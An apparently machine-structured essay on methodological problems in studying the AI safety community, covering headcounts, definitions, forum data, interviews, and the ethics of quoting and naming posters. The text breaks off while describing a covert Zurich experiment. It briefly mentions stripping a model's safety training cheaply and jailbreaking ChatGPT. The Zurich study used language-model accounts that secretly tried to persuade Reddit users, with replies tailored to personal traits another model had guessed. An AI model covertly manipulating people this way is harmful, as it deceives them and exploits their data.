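# Methodological Problems in Studying the AI Safety Community

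## Who is being studied, and why is it difficult?

The AI safety community is the loosely bounded set of people and organisations working to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms they mostly have in mind are AI systems escaping human control, AI making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and small groups using AI to take power. Sociologists, anthropologists and scholars of science and technology have begun to study this community, much as earlier scholars studied physicists and engineers. They read what members write, interview them and, where they can, spend time among them. These methods are well established, but they are difficult to apply here because of how the community writes, works and talks about itself. The difficulties arise whether or not the community is right about AI.

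Most early members of the AI safety community came from two older movements. The rationalist community, which aims at better reasoning, grew around blogs and the forum LessWrong. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and it remains a major source of people and money for AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a central rationalist writer, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, many prominent researchers say his essays and very long Harry Potter fan fiction drew them into the field. Most academics considered AI safety fringe until quite recently.

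The community now has many institutions. Its members talk on LessWrong, the more selective AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. Many of its researchers work at non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests the most advanced AI models. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, above all Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). By Transformer's count, Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into this area since January 2024. Student societies and training programmes such as MATS, which pairs beginners with mentors, bring in recruits. Some university groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, do their own research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams, and the British and American governments have institutes that evaluate AI models.

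People move freely between these places. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (out of which METR grew), and then became head of safety at the American government institute. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, adds that colleagues in the San Francisco Bay Area are often also close friends or partners. Ten people interviewed in Berkeley may belong to one circle of acquaintances, so a social scientist should not treat their agreement as ten separate pieces of evidence.

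### How many people?

The most detailed recent count is a forum post, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). Its author used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one) each had working on AI safety. The estimates came to 620 in active technical organisations and 489 in policy, governance and advocacy, or about 1,100 in all. The author had counted roughly 400 in 2022.

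Readers corrected figures in the comments. The list gave the Berkeley center 10 technical people, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. It gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25, but a member of that centre thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Chinese institutes were largely missing. The governance list includes staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic, and the technical list includes one non-profit, Apart Research, twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. The count also includes 50 officials at the European AI Office, some of whom may never have read LessWrong. The figures are therefore too high for some groups and too low for others, and even an accurate headcount of organisations would be only a rough measure of the community.

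A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* noticed that it put over 100 technical researchers in the field in 2016, while the same author's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), had put fewer than 50 for that year. The author had learned only later of some people who had worked on the subject for years. If that is still happening, the latest figure is too low as well. The people missing from it are probably those with the weakest ties to the well-known organisations. This is selection bias, an error that arises because the people observed differ systematically from those who are not.

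80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with roots in effective altruism, also suspects an undercount, because the list covers only organisations that label their work "AI safety". Its article *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* suggests a few thousand people instead. The article doesn't show how it reached that number, but it argues that the field is badly short of people, so a smaller figure would have better supported its case. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), written from outside the community, roughly estimates safety staffing at AI companies and concludes that these staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The evidence allows little more precision than a range of one thousand to a few thousand people across all types of employer.

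### Where does the community end?

People disagree about what counts as AI safety, so better counting alone would not settle the size of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes three conceptions. Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophes that future systems might cause. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies and manages hazards in engineered systems. It includes specialists who make models robust to attack but excludes philosophers who argue that intelligent machines would seek power.

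Many AI safety researchers would probably agree with the first definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that practice often follows the others. They explain how both can be true with a borrowed distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members think they apply, and its operative concept, which actually governs how they sort cases. Wikipedia's article on AI safety illustrates the gap by defining the field in terms of accidents, misuse and other harms in general, then describing it as particularly concerned with existential risks. Asking members to define AI safety in a questionnaire will tend to collect the manifest concept. To find the operative one, a social scientist has to look at who gets grants, jobs and invitations.

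The AI safety community is hard to define simply by separating it from "AI ethics", the research tradition concerned with fairness and accountability. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, call that division a false binary and describe where the two camps differ and where they are alike. The journalist McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, likewise describes many factions in the wider public argument.

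Members also disagree about the boundary. *PSA*, which two of them posted on LessWrong in June 2026, claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, that is, on ensuring that systems far more capable than people will share human values or follow human instructions. It named the Alignment Research Center, probably one newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. It classed evaluations, policy and most other safety work as indirect. A commenter objected that research on today's models will probably carry over to stronger ones, and estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The two sides largely agreed about who was doing what, but disagreed about whether work on present systems bears on future ones. Their estimates of the population therefore depended on their answers to a technical question.

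| Rule for inclusion | Resulting population |
|---|---|
| Works directly on aligning superintelligent AI (*PSA*) | Almost nobody |
| Does direct alignment research, including on current models (a commenter on *PSA*) | A few hundred |
| Works on AI safety at a listed organisation (*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*) | About 1,100 |
| Focuses on the most important risks from advanced AI, whatever the employer's label (80,000 Hours) | A few thousand |
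| Does research aimed at reducing any harm from AI (Harding and Kirk-Giannini's preferred definition) | Larger again; they give no figure |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the widest definition because they think it would bring neglected work into funding and policy discussions and so reduce harm. Their argument is about what the field should become. A social scientist who wants to describe an existing group has good reason to use a narrower definition, since people who study biased hiring software and people who fear human extinction often read different forums and go to different conferences. Ahmed and colleagues did roughly this in a 2024 study that Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite, characterising AI safety practitioners by their interest in preventing long-term catastrophes. However, disciplinary boundaries affect who counts as an expert and whom governments consult, so a study that adopts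 the members' own boundary lends it some authority. Stating the definition openly and interviewing a few people it excludes would partly offset this.

### Where the community publishes

Most sciences publish through journals and conferences, after other specialists have reviewed the work. Machine learning has moved towards preprints, which are papers put online before review, and some AI safety researchers go further and publish first, or mainly, on LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger reported on LessWrong that researchers outside universities had given these reasons for avoiding academic venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they did not know how to write academic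 papers, and they were busy and did not want to.

A search of journal databases will therefore miss much of what these people think, along with the objections to it, which appear in the comments under forum posts. The corrections from Berkeley and Cambridge to the 2025 headcount are in the comments, but the figure of 1,100 is repeated without them. Replies to outside studies also often appear on these forums rather than in the journals that published the studies. The texts can change too. *PSA* now opens with a note in which its authors call their original title unnecessarily provocative, so the earliest comments respond to a title the post no longer has.

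Company staff write under tighter rules. Transformer dates the change to around 2022, when firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to commercialise their products and restricted what employees could publish. A former OpenAI employee described a review by policy, communications and legal staff that dealt mostly with appearances, and said it affected which projects people were willing to start. This is one anonymous account and can't establish what happens across the industry, but if it is even partly right, a company team's silence on a subject is not good evidence that the team lacks interest in it.

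Some opinions in the AI safety community are never written down. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, set out to learn what the community believes about its own strategy. It found the written record insufficient because many ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at companies and shared offices.

### Methods, and two meanings of "reflexive"

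That project was an interview study, in which an interviewer questions chosen people and compares their answers. Its 17 interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer had topics to cover but could follow up on the answers. Ethnography is the study of a group through sustained contact with its members, usually by watching, taking part and interviewing. It is the method most likely to reveal differences between what people say they do and what they do. Computational text analysis uses software to find patterns, such as recurring topics or who replies to whom, in more text than anyone could read. It suits a community with years of forum archives, though it can cover only what people posted.

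All these methods raise questions of positionality, meaning how a social scientist's background, commitments, funding and relationship to the people studied affect the research. A former member may get franker interviews but overlook what an outsider would find strange. A grant from a critic of the AI industry, or from Coefficient Giving, may influence the research in other ways.

Social scientists use the word reflexivity both for examining their own influence in this way and for a community's examination of itself. The AI safety community examines itself constantly. Its members count themselves and dispute the counts, and Krueger told LessWrong readers in a post there that some established academics think them ignorant and overconfident. Neither kind of reflexivity guarantees the other, and neither guarantees accuracy. A community can criticise itself at length and always leave out the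 same thing, and a scholar can declare a bias and then do nothing about it. The community's self-study also directly shapes outside research. Apart from Olson's, every headcount above comes from people in or close to the community, so an outsider who uses one to draw a sample starts with a list that insiders made.

### Old difficulties in a new combination

The AI safety community is difficult to study for five reasons: much of the evidence is online, the people studied reply to what is written about them, important institutions are closed to outsiders, the dispute over AI is partisan, and the subject matter is technical. Earlier researchers faced each of these problems. Sharon Traweek had to understand a good deal of particle physics to write *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (1988), an ethnography of physicists in the United States and Japan. Hugh Gusterson, a former campaigner against nuclear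 weapons, studied weapons designers at the Livermore laboratory in California for *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He had no security clearance, so he got to know them largely outside the laboratory. Gabriella Coleman followed free-software hackers through mailing lists and chat channels, as well as in person, for *Coding Freedom* (2013). In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal persuaded a cultural studies journal to print a parody of its own style, the best-known episode in a decade of quarrels between scientists and the scholars who wrote about them.

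It is rarer for one group to present all of these difficulties. Weapons designers had secrets, opponents and difficult physics, but they did not debate their work every day on a public forum. Free-software hackers did much of their arguing in public, and anyone who could read their code was free to do so. In the AI safety community, the difficulties also make one another worse. Because the companies are closed, social scientists rely more on the forums, where the people freest to post are overrepresented. When a member objects to a finding on technical grounds, an outsider who cannot follow the argument cannot tell a real correction from a partisan defence, and the person who could settle the matter may work for a company that restricts what she can write. A commenter on *PSA* made a similar complaint from inside the community, saying that people at AI companies probably have relevant private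 information about alignment, but also extra incentives that make their judgement harder to trust.

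## What does online fieldwork capture, and what does it miss?

Online fieldwork, which is ethnographic or textual research on forums, social media and chat groups, is the cheapest way into the AI safety community. For an outsider without contacts it may be the only one. LessWrong alone holds more than a decade of argument. Every post has a date, so a social scientist can see what a member thought in 2021 without relying on that person's memory, and can read the objections that others raised at the time. No interviewer's question prompted any of it. (Whether one may quote it is a separate matter.)

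However, the archive is a poor sample of the community. Most people who read a forum never write on it, and moderators, voters and finally the social scientist select from what the others write. One study of LessWrong compared how members wrote about AI risk in the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It reported its numbers at nearly every step, which shows how much was left out.

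| Material | Number |
|---|---|
| Visits to LessWrong in a month (2025) | About 1.7 million |
| People who commented on the collected posts | 1,622 |
| People who wrote those posts | 454 |
| Posts collected, covering two years | 901 |
| Posts that software classified | 884 |
| Posts that people also classified, to check the software | 40 |
| Posts and comments that the team read to find its categories | 20 |
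| Further posts that the team read to refine them | 6 |

### From readers to a dataset

One reader can make dozens of visits a month, so the table does not show what share of readers write, though it is clearly small. Silent readers matter a great deal to studies of influence, because a government official may read the forum for years and act on what she reads but leave no trace in the archive.

Researchers usually learn about such people through surveys. LessWrong's 2023 community survey had 558 respondents. Their median age was 29, 89% were male by sex at birth, about half lived in the United States, and 57% worked in computing. These figures describe people willing to fill in a long questionnaire for a website they like, and only a minority of them answered some of the questions. The mean IQ was 134, but only 25% of respondents, about 140 people, gave a score.

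Suppose the other 75% would have averaged 115. The overall mean would then be 0.25 × 134 + 0.75 × 115 = 119.75. The error equals the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups, here 0.75 × 19, or about 14 points. If the non-respondents would have averaged 130, the error would be only 3 points. Nothing in the survey shows which case is closer to the truth, and recruiting more respondents would not help if the same kind of person kept leaving the question blank. The same arithmetic applies to any claim about LessWrong's readers that is based on its posts. Far more than 75% of readers do not post, so the error would be nearly as large as the difference between those who post and those who don't.

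Posts are also unevenly spread among the people who do write. The study cites its 454 post authors and 1,622 commenters as a sign of broad participation rather than dominance by a small group, but those totals don't rule out dominance. They would be the same if 453 people had written one post each and one person had written 448. Judging dominance requires knowing how many posts the most active members wrote. It would also help to know where those members work, since company staff who need approval to publish are probably scarce among them.

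LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first contribution and reject those that fall below the site's standards. This keeps out a lot of poor material, but also some beginners and hostile critics, so a social scientist who finds the discussion careful and courteous is partly observing the effects of moderation.

Members then vote posts up or down, which determines what people see. A vote counts for more if the voter has more "karma", the site's running score of approval, so long-standing members have the most say. For its first reading, the study's team chose the 20 documents with the most upvotes. This is a reasonable way to find what established members admire but a bad way to find disagreements, because a post that divides the forum can end up with the same middling score as one that hardly anyone noticed.

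Deletion is harder to detect. Software that collects posts in 2025 gets only what is still online, and authors remove or rewrite things they regret. *PSA*, for example, no longer has its original title. Embarrassing predictions are presumably more likely to disappear than good ones, which would make the community look wiser than it was. Researchers can guard against future losses by saving dated copies, but this doesn't recover what is already gone.

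The social scientist also chooses which posts to include. The study covered only posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment", so it left out any post about policy or hiring that had neither tag, even if the post revealed a lot about attitudes to risk.

Much of the community's thinking is never published. Drafts circulate in shared documents, and the sharpest objections may stay in the comments. In private chats and at parties, people can say that they distrust a colleague's work or doubt a view they defend in public. A post may thus come at the end of a long conversation, and an outsider who sees only the post will tend to underestimate the disagreement behind it. Five posts with the same conclusion are also not independent if their writers commented on one another's drafts.

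### Did ChatGPT change what LessWrong worried about?

The team read posts closely and identified two ways of writing about danger. In "abstract" posts, writers reason philosophically about future systems that might destroy humanity through their own actions. In "tangible" posts, they rely on experiments and consider what people could do with present systems, such as stripping out a model's safety training for less than $200. The team wrote 32 example sentences of each kind, then used software to score every post by how closely its meaning matched each set, giving most weight to the single best match. The share of posts leaning towards tangible risk rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. A smaller shift followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, but it was no longer statistically significant when the team kept only the posts the software classified most confidently.

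To check the software, three people classified 40 posts and then agreed on a verdict for each. The software matched 34 of the 40 verdicts (85%). With so few posts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 93% because of sampling error alone. Random classification mistakes would usually make a real change look smaller, so they don't threaten the main finding.

The study's design makes classification errors that depend on a post's date likely, and these could distort the shift it found toward tangible risk. One example sentence for tangible risk is about "jailbreaking" ChatGPT, that is, tricking it into ignoring its restrictions. Nobody could mention ChatGPT before it existed, so later posts may score as more tangible partly because they contain the product's name. The categories also came from two of 108 clusters of posts, which the team had picked because activity in them seemed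 to change around the release dates, so they were drawn from the material most likely to show a shift. Members quite likely did begin to write more about current systems once they had one to use, but the size of the change is much less certain. Repeating the analysis with all product names removed would be easy and would resolve much of the doubt.

The paper also concludes that LessWrong did not divide into two camps, because 94% of authors had written posts of both kinds with the loosest cutoff for excluding ambiguous posts. This cannot be true of all 454 authors. At most about 350 of the 884 posts leaned towards tangible risk, so unless many of them had several authors, no more than about 350 authors (77%) can have written one. The 94% may refer only to people who posted often. With the strictest cutoff, the figure fell to 2.3%, so the conclusion about camps depends heavily on how much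 ambiguity the analyst allows.

### When a language model does the reading

An analysis of about 400,000 tweets went further and left the interpretation to a language model. It began with around 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts known for good discussion of AI and added others that those accounts followed. It then excluded organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, and collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each of about 740 accounts. The model summarised each person's views. It also searched the web and estimated each person's "p(doom)", the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe, and when they expect very advanced AI. Grouping the summaries produced five camps, ranging from people who trust institutions to make AI safe to people who doubt that present methods lead to general intelligence at all.

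A map like this depends on the accounts it starts from, and a different 50 might have produced a different map. It also leaves out AI safety researchers who don't tweet. Because of the cap of 1,000 tweets per person, the tweets cover different time spans for different people. Someone who posts 20 times a day is represented by the last 50 days, while an occasional user's tweets may go back to March 2023, the earliest date allowed.

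The estimates of belief are the weakest part of the tweet analysis. Many people have never given a p(doom), and a model asked for one will often supply a number anyway. The author describes no comparison with what the same people say when asked. In a companion analysis of Bluesky and Truth Social in the same write-up, GPT-5 sometimes missed a joke or sarcasm and cited a post as support for the opposite of what it meant. People who discuss the end of the world on Twitter joke about it a lot. A 2026 abstract on the conference site NomadIT describes an experiment in which GPT judged the sentiment of YouTube comments. It reports biases and an opaque process in which the model was itself interpreting the comments. A fair test of the tweet analysis would be to hide the tweets in which people state their p(doom) and see how close the model's estimates come.

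### Posts that a machine helped to write

Language models also write forum posts, and how much this matters depends on what the social scientist wants to know. If a member gives a model her argument, reads the result and publishes it under her own name, the post is still fair evidence of her position, because other members will hold her to it. It is weaker evidence of her reasons, since the model may have supplied some of them, and poor evidence of her confidence, since the model may also have chosen the hedges. Posts from an account with no person behind it are not evidence of any member's opinion, though the replies to them may be.

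AI-assisted writing most affects methods that rely on wording. The LessWrong study distinguished two kinds of post partly by their style, which was philosophical in one and experimental in the other. Its material ends in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. The same analysis of posts from 2026 would partly measure the writing style of a few popular models. If many members use the same model to polish their drafts, their prose will become more similar even if their opinions do not, and researchers using topic-finding software could mistake this for growing consensus.

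Machine-written posts are a new version of an older problem for online researchers, whose subjects sometimes deceive them about who they are. *Ethnography in the open science and digital age* (Jerolmack, Murphy and Reyes, 2024) introduces an article by Lisa Owens about such deception. The usual defence is to know people for longer and through more than one channel, and it works here too. A social scientist can compare a member's recent posts with those from before ChatGPT, ask how she drafts, and see whether she defends the same view in a live conversation. None of this is practical for 400,000 tweets. Machine writing therefore weakens forum text as evidence of belief much more for large automated studies than for someone following 30 people over several years. It also makes the older archive more valuable, since people wrote nearly all of it themselves.

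### Studying papers instead

Some scholars avoid the forums and read academic papers. What they find depends on which papers they collect.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) wanted to expose the unstated assumptions in writing about existential risk from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for texts that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They got 233 results, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 81 papers after reading abstracts and then full texts. They included only indexed, peer-reviewed work because they expected it to have passed rigorous scrutiny, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

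The restriction excludes LessWrong, the books that drew many people into the field, and any preprint that never reached an indexed journal. The search terms exclude more work because they did not include "alignment". A technical paper on making models follow instructions would come up only if it also mentioned catastrophe or extinction.

In the 81 papers, Bareis and colleagues found bold claims with little support, and a considerable number of authors who tied the loss of human control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. The opposite view is easy to find on LessWrong. One post, which the ChatGPT study presents as an especially vivid case of abstract risk, calls it a misconception that the danger has to do with self-awareness and attributes the danger instead to any plan powerful enough to reach a very ambitious goal. A single post cannot represent the community, but this one was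 prominent enough for another research team to pick it out, and a search confined to journals could not have found it. The 81 papers are good evidence about journal articles on AI and extinction but poor evidence about what AI safety researchers believe, and a reader who sees only the phrase "existential risk discourse" could easily confuse the two.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. For ethics, they took the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from the publications of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. They read only titles and abstracts. They excluded blog posts, which usually lack the catalogue information their method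 needed, but acknowledged that researchers often discuss the latest safety work there. They also say their way of selecting papers may have introduced bias.

The collection uses different selection rules for ethics and safety papers. An ethics paper was included if one of the two conferences had accepted it, whatever its subject. A safety paper had to come from the earlier review or a chosen source and pass a check that it was about AI safety. A paper on hiring bias from a safety organisation might fail that check. The selection could therefore explain some of the contrast that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report between the ethics papers' focus on injustice and present harms and the safety papers' focus on anticipated dangers. Their finding that both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance is less vulnerable to this problem, because excluding mixed papers would tend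 to hide common ground. They describe problems in the literature and say that connecting the communities themselves would take anthropological or sociological research.

### Following the money to the forums

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, studied how the community holds together and how it produces claims that others accept as knowledge. They looked at web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that close networks and shared jargon give the community influence but also create a risk of intellectual monoculture.

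Where researchers start affects what they find. In Overthink's podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that her team began with the FTX Future Fund to find out who does AI safety work. The fund was the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whose exchange collapsed in 2022. The team also looked early on at 80,000 Hours and its job board. Starting with the fund makes sense for studying how money spreads ideas. But in a study of how closely AI safety is tied to effective altruism, it biases the result toward close ties, since people paid by an effective altruist fund are more likely than others to have them.

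The fund's list also included people with hardly any connection to the movement. Ahmed told the podcast host Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to get out of teaching for a term and thought of it as just another grant. The team could have tested how much the starting point mattered by starting again from a different list, such as one of researchers who had presented safety papers at a machine learning conference.

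The paper came out in a special issue of the journal First Monday. The issue's editors told Hendrix that they had gathered papers on power in AI that had trouble getting published, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Earlier reviewers had objected that some of these papers generalised too much about people. One editor, Jacob Metcalf, rejected that complaint and argued that computing venues discourage criticism of their own community. He may be right about the venues, but reviewers who share a paper's outlook are less likely to ask whether a different sample would have changed the result.

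### What people said when someone asked

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews published by FAR.AI, suggests that the community is less uniform than warnings about monoculture imply. The interviewer, who spoke to people between March 2023 and February 2024, found more opposition to standard views than expected and thought the field was more divided than outsiders might suppose. Seven respondents at least partly accepted the usual story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, while four expected something quite different. Some respondents named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the community's mistakes.

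These numbers can't be read as percentages of the community, because the interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, and a lot of disagreement among them should be expected. The questions changed as the project went on, and not every topic came up in every interview, so "seven" means at least seven. One respondent, Adam Gleave, is a co-founder of FAR.AI and also commented on drafts. Everyone approached already took existential risk from AI seriously to some degree. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although several respondents criticised it.

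The last two gaps are at opposite ends of the range of opinion, since the institute is known for its pessimism and the other missing group doesn't take existential risk seriously. The true range is therefore probably wider than the interviews suggest. The interviews can't show how many people hold each view, but they do show that people the interviewer regarded as experts disagree on basic questions.

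Interviews and forums can give different impressions without either being wrong. To dispute the takeover story on a forum, a member has to spend hours writing a post and then defend it against well-prepared opponents, while in an interview she only has to answer a question. The two studies also looked at different things. People can share a vocabulary, a set of funders and a habit of putting probabilities on everything and still disagree about what will happen, so a study of shared practices could find a monoculture and miss the dissent that FAR.AI found.

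### When does online work count as ethnography?

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* calls the study by Ahmed and colleagues an ethnography. Readers expect an ethnographer to know what people mean and how they live, as well as what they publish. *What is ethnographic about digital ethnography?* (Forberg and Schilt, 2023) distinguishes ethnography from content analysis by whether the researcher has sustained contact with the people studied. Content analysis turns existing texts into data, and the analyst can do it without anyone noticing. An ethnographer has to decide how to present herself and how far to join in, and her presence affects what she observes.

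Researchers can have contact with the people they study entirely online. Forberg used a new smartphone to follow supporters of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, for four months. He watched how his own activity changed what the apps recommended to him, got to know followers and interviewed them by text and voice. Jerolmack and colleagues conclude from this work that online ethnography can be as rich as face-to-face ethnography, provided the researcher does more than lurk.

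By this test the ChatGPT study of LessWrong is content analysis, since the "immersion" it describes consisted of reading posts and keeping a journal. The work of Ahmed and colleagues is harder to place. Observing public forums, forecasting sites and competitions would not be enough for Forberg and Schilt unless the observers also interacted with the people who use them. Ahmed had met members for years as a graduate student at Berkeley and has interviewed many since. However, a talk notice from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists research on the working practices of alignment researchers as a separate project by the same team, so the 2024 paper should not be credited with everything the team learned elsewhere.

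Van Voorst and Ahlin (2024), in *Key points for an ethnography of AI*, put more weight on the quality of the contact than on its length. They ask for committed fieldwork, even if it is short, trust between the social scientist and participants, and attention to evidence that is subtle, ambiguous or "absent-present", which seems to mean things that matter in a setting though nobody there points them out. One example of ambiguous evidence comes from Ahmed, who told Overthink that since 2019 she has met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who say they don't really identify as effective altruists and just like the community. A search for posts by self-described effective altruists would miss these people, though a count of T-shirts at a conference would include them. Someone who sees the shirt and hears the remark learns that a person can belong to the movement socially without accepting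 its ideas.

People who know that a social scientist is in the room may choose their words for her benefit, which someone writing a forum post in 2021 could not have done. Online and in-person evidence are most useful when one person collects both. She can show an old thread to the member who started it and ask who read the draft, which objections never made it into the comments, and who disagreed but kept quiet. The thread's dates and wording limit how far the member can improve the story in hindsight, and the member's answers fill in some of what the thread leaves out.

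## May social scientists quote and name people who post in public?

A social scientist who finds a revealing thread on LessWrong has to decide how much of it to quote. Anyone can read the forum, and American research rules generally exempt the use of public material from full ethical review. However, a comment can do its writer more harm in a published study than it did in an old forum thread.

People write for the readers they expect. In a 2018 survey of Twitter users, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes found that few had known researchers might use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first. LessWrong members may be more relaxed, since many of them post in the hope that strangers will take up their arguments. But the same person can publish an essay on AI policy to persuade a wide audience and that week write a comment telling a few dozen regulars that she is thinking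 of quitting her job.

Replacing a commenter's name with "User A" won't protect her if the study prints her exact words, because a search engine will lead back to the comment. Members of this community read what outsiders write about them, so someone will probably run the search. Using her forum pseudonym would also give her little protection. A LessWrong pseudonym may be more than ten years old, with a reputation and friendships attached, and other members may know who is behind it.

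The community is also small enough for members to recognise one another from a description. A study might describe someone as a former physicist who works at a certain company in a certain specialism. If each detail independently fits one person in ten, only about one of the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 count would fit all three (1,100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.1). Sociologists call identifying someone this way deductive disclosure, and removing names does not prevent it.

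### What each way of using a post costs

The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) published its first ethical guidelines in 2002. In a roundtable notice, AoIR (2026) describes the 2019 version as extending the earlier frameworks to big data, AI and every stage of a research project. The guidelines mostly offer questions to work through case by case, such as what users of a site expect and who could be harmed if a study exposed them. Researchers have a greater duty to protect writers who are more vulnerable. Where a dataset has too many authors to ask, one suggestion is to seek consent later, only from the few the researcher wants to quote. This suits forum research well, since the team that classified 884 LessWrong posts could hardly have written to all 454 authors but could have written to the handful it quoted.

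Readers learn the most when the social scientist names the writer and links to the post, because they can then check the wording, read the replies and decide whether the social scientist has been fair. Naming the writer also gives credit, which matters when the post contains an original idea. But it can also bring the writer unwelcome attention.

Asking for consent keeps these advantages if the writer agrees, but people who agree probably differ from people who refuse. A senior researcher with a secure job has less to lose than a new employee, so a study that quotes only with permission will tend to overrepresent confident people. The request may also prompt a nervous writer to delete the post.

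Paraphrasing a post makes it harder to find by searching, but readers can no longer see the writer's exact words. Those words matter in a community where people argue over whether a risk is "plausible" or "likely". A composite character, which combines several people into one invented person, hides individuals better than paraphrase does. Annette Markham, a scholar of internet research, defended such fabrication in 2012 as a way to protect people whose words are searchable. But readers cannot check a composite, and it may combine opinions that no single person holds.

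Ethnographers disagree about how far readers should be able to check their work, and Jerolmack and colleagues set out the positions. Steven Lubet, a law professor, thinks ethnographers should name sources, check facts and perhaps share raw data. Shamus Khan and his co-authors, who studied students' sexual practices, reply that participants would have told them less under such rules, and that masking the data enough to protect participants would have made it meaningless. Michelle Cera, who studied QAnon followers, argues that some social media posts should not count as public.

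Lubet's case is strongest for arguments that people publish under their own names to influence others. If the head of an AI safety organisation posts a strategy for the field, a study should name and quote her. Khan's case is stronger for personal disclosures, even on an open forum. For these, a social scientist can paraphrase and let a colleague bound by confidentiality compare the paraphrases with the originals. Readers then have to trust the colleague as well as the social scientist.

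### The New York Times and Scott Alexander's surname

In June 2020 Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, was preparing an article about the rationalist community and one of its favourite blogs, Slate Star Codex. The blogger, a psychiatrist, wrote under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander. When he learned that the newspaper intended to print his surname, he deleted the blog. Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, reports that 8,000 people signed a petition asking the newspaper to keep his professional and blogging identities apart. Aaronson, a computer scientist friendly with many rationalists, signed it and had spent hours helping Metz with the article.

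Alexander said that patients who found the blog might no longer be able to treat him simply as their doctor, and that he had received death threats. Metz gave his side in the article, which came out in February 2021. He had told Alexander that he could not guarantee him anonymity, and the surname was already easy to find, because people had shared it online for years and Alexander had used it in a scientific journal. The public also had an interest in knowing the name, because the blog had influential readers in the technology industry, and newspaper readers can judge an influential writer better if they know who he is.

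The two sides were partly talking about different searches. Metz was right that the surname was easy to find, but he started from the pseudonym. A patient would start from the surname, and a New York Times article containing it would lead her straight to the blog, so printing the name would still have changed a good deal for Alexander.

Before the article appeared, Alexander left his clinic, opened his own practice and began blogging again under his real name, Scott Siskind. By then people had been arguing about the name for months, though nobody outside the newspaper had read the article. The argument also affected how people read the article once it came out. The article said the blog "vanished" when Metz approached its author, and Aaronson objected that this made a psychiatrist protecting his patients sound like a fugitive. Aaronson found no false statements in the article but thought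 it insinuated bad motives throughout.

Some of the people Aaronson had suggested as sources were furious that he had passed on their email addresses without asking. He first wrote that he would talk to Metz again, but changed his mind after reading the comments on his post. A sociologist who approaches the same people for interviews may meet the same suspicion, whatever her policy on names. She has less reason than a newspaper to print a surname, since she can analyse a blog's arguments and influence under the name its readers know.

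### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich went further than quoting people without permission. They secretly took part in discussions on Change My View, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its results, describes how the team's accounts posted comments written by language models between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after the team discarded those that had since been deleted.

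The team randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's posting history. In the third, a model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.

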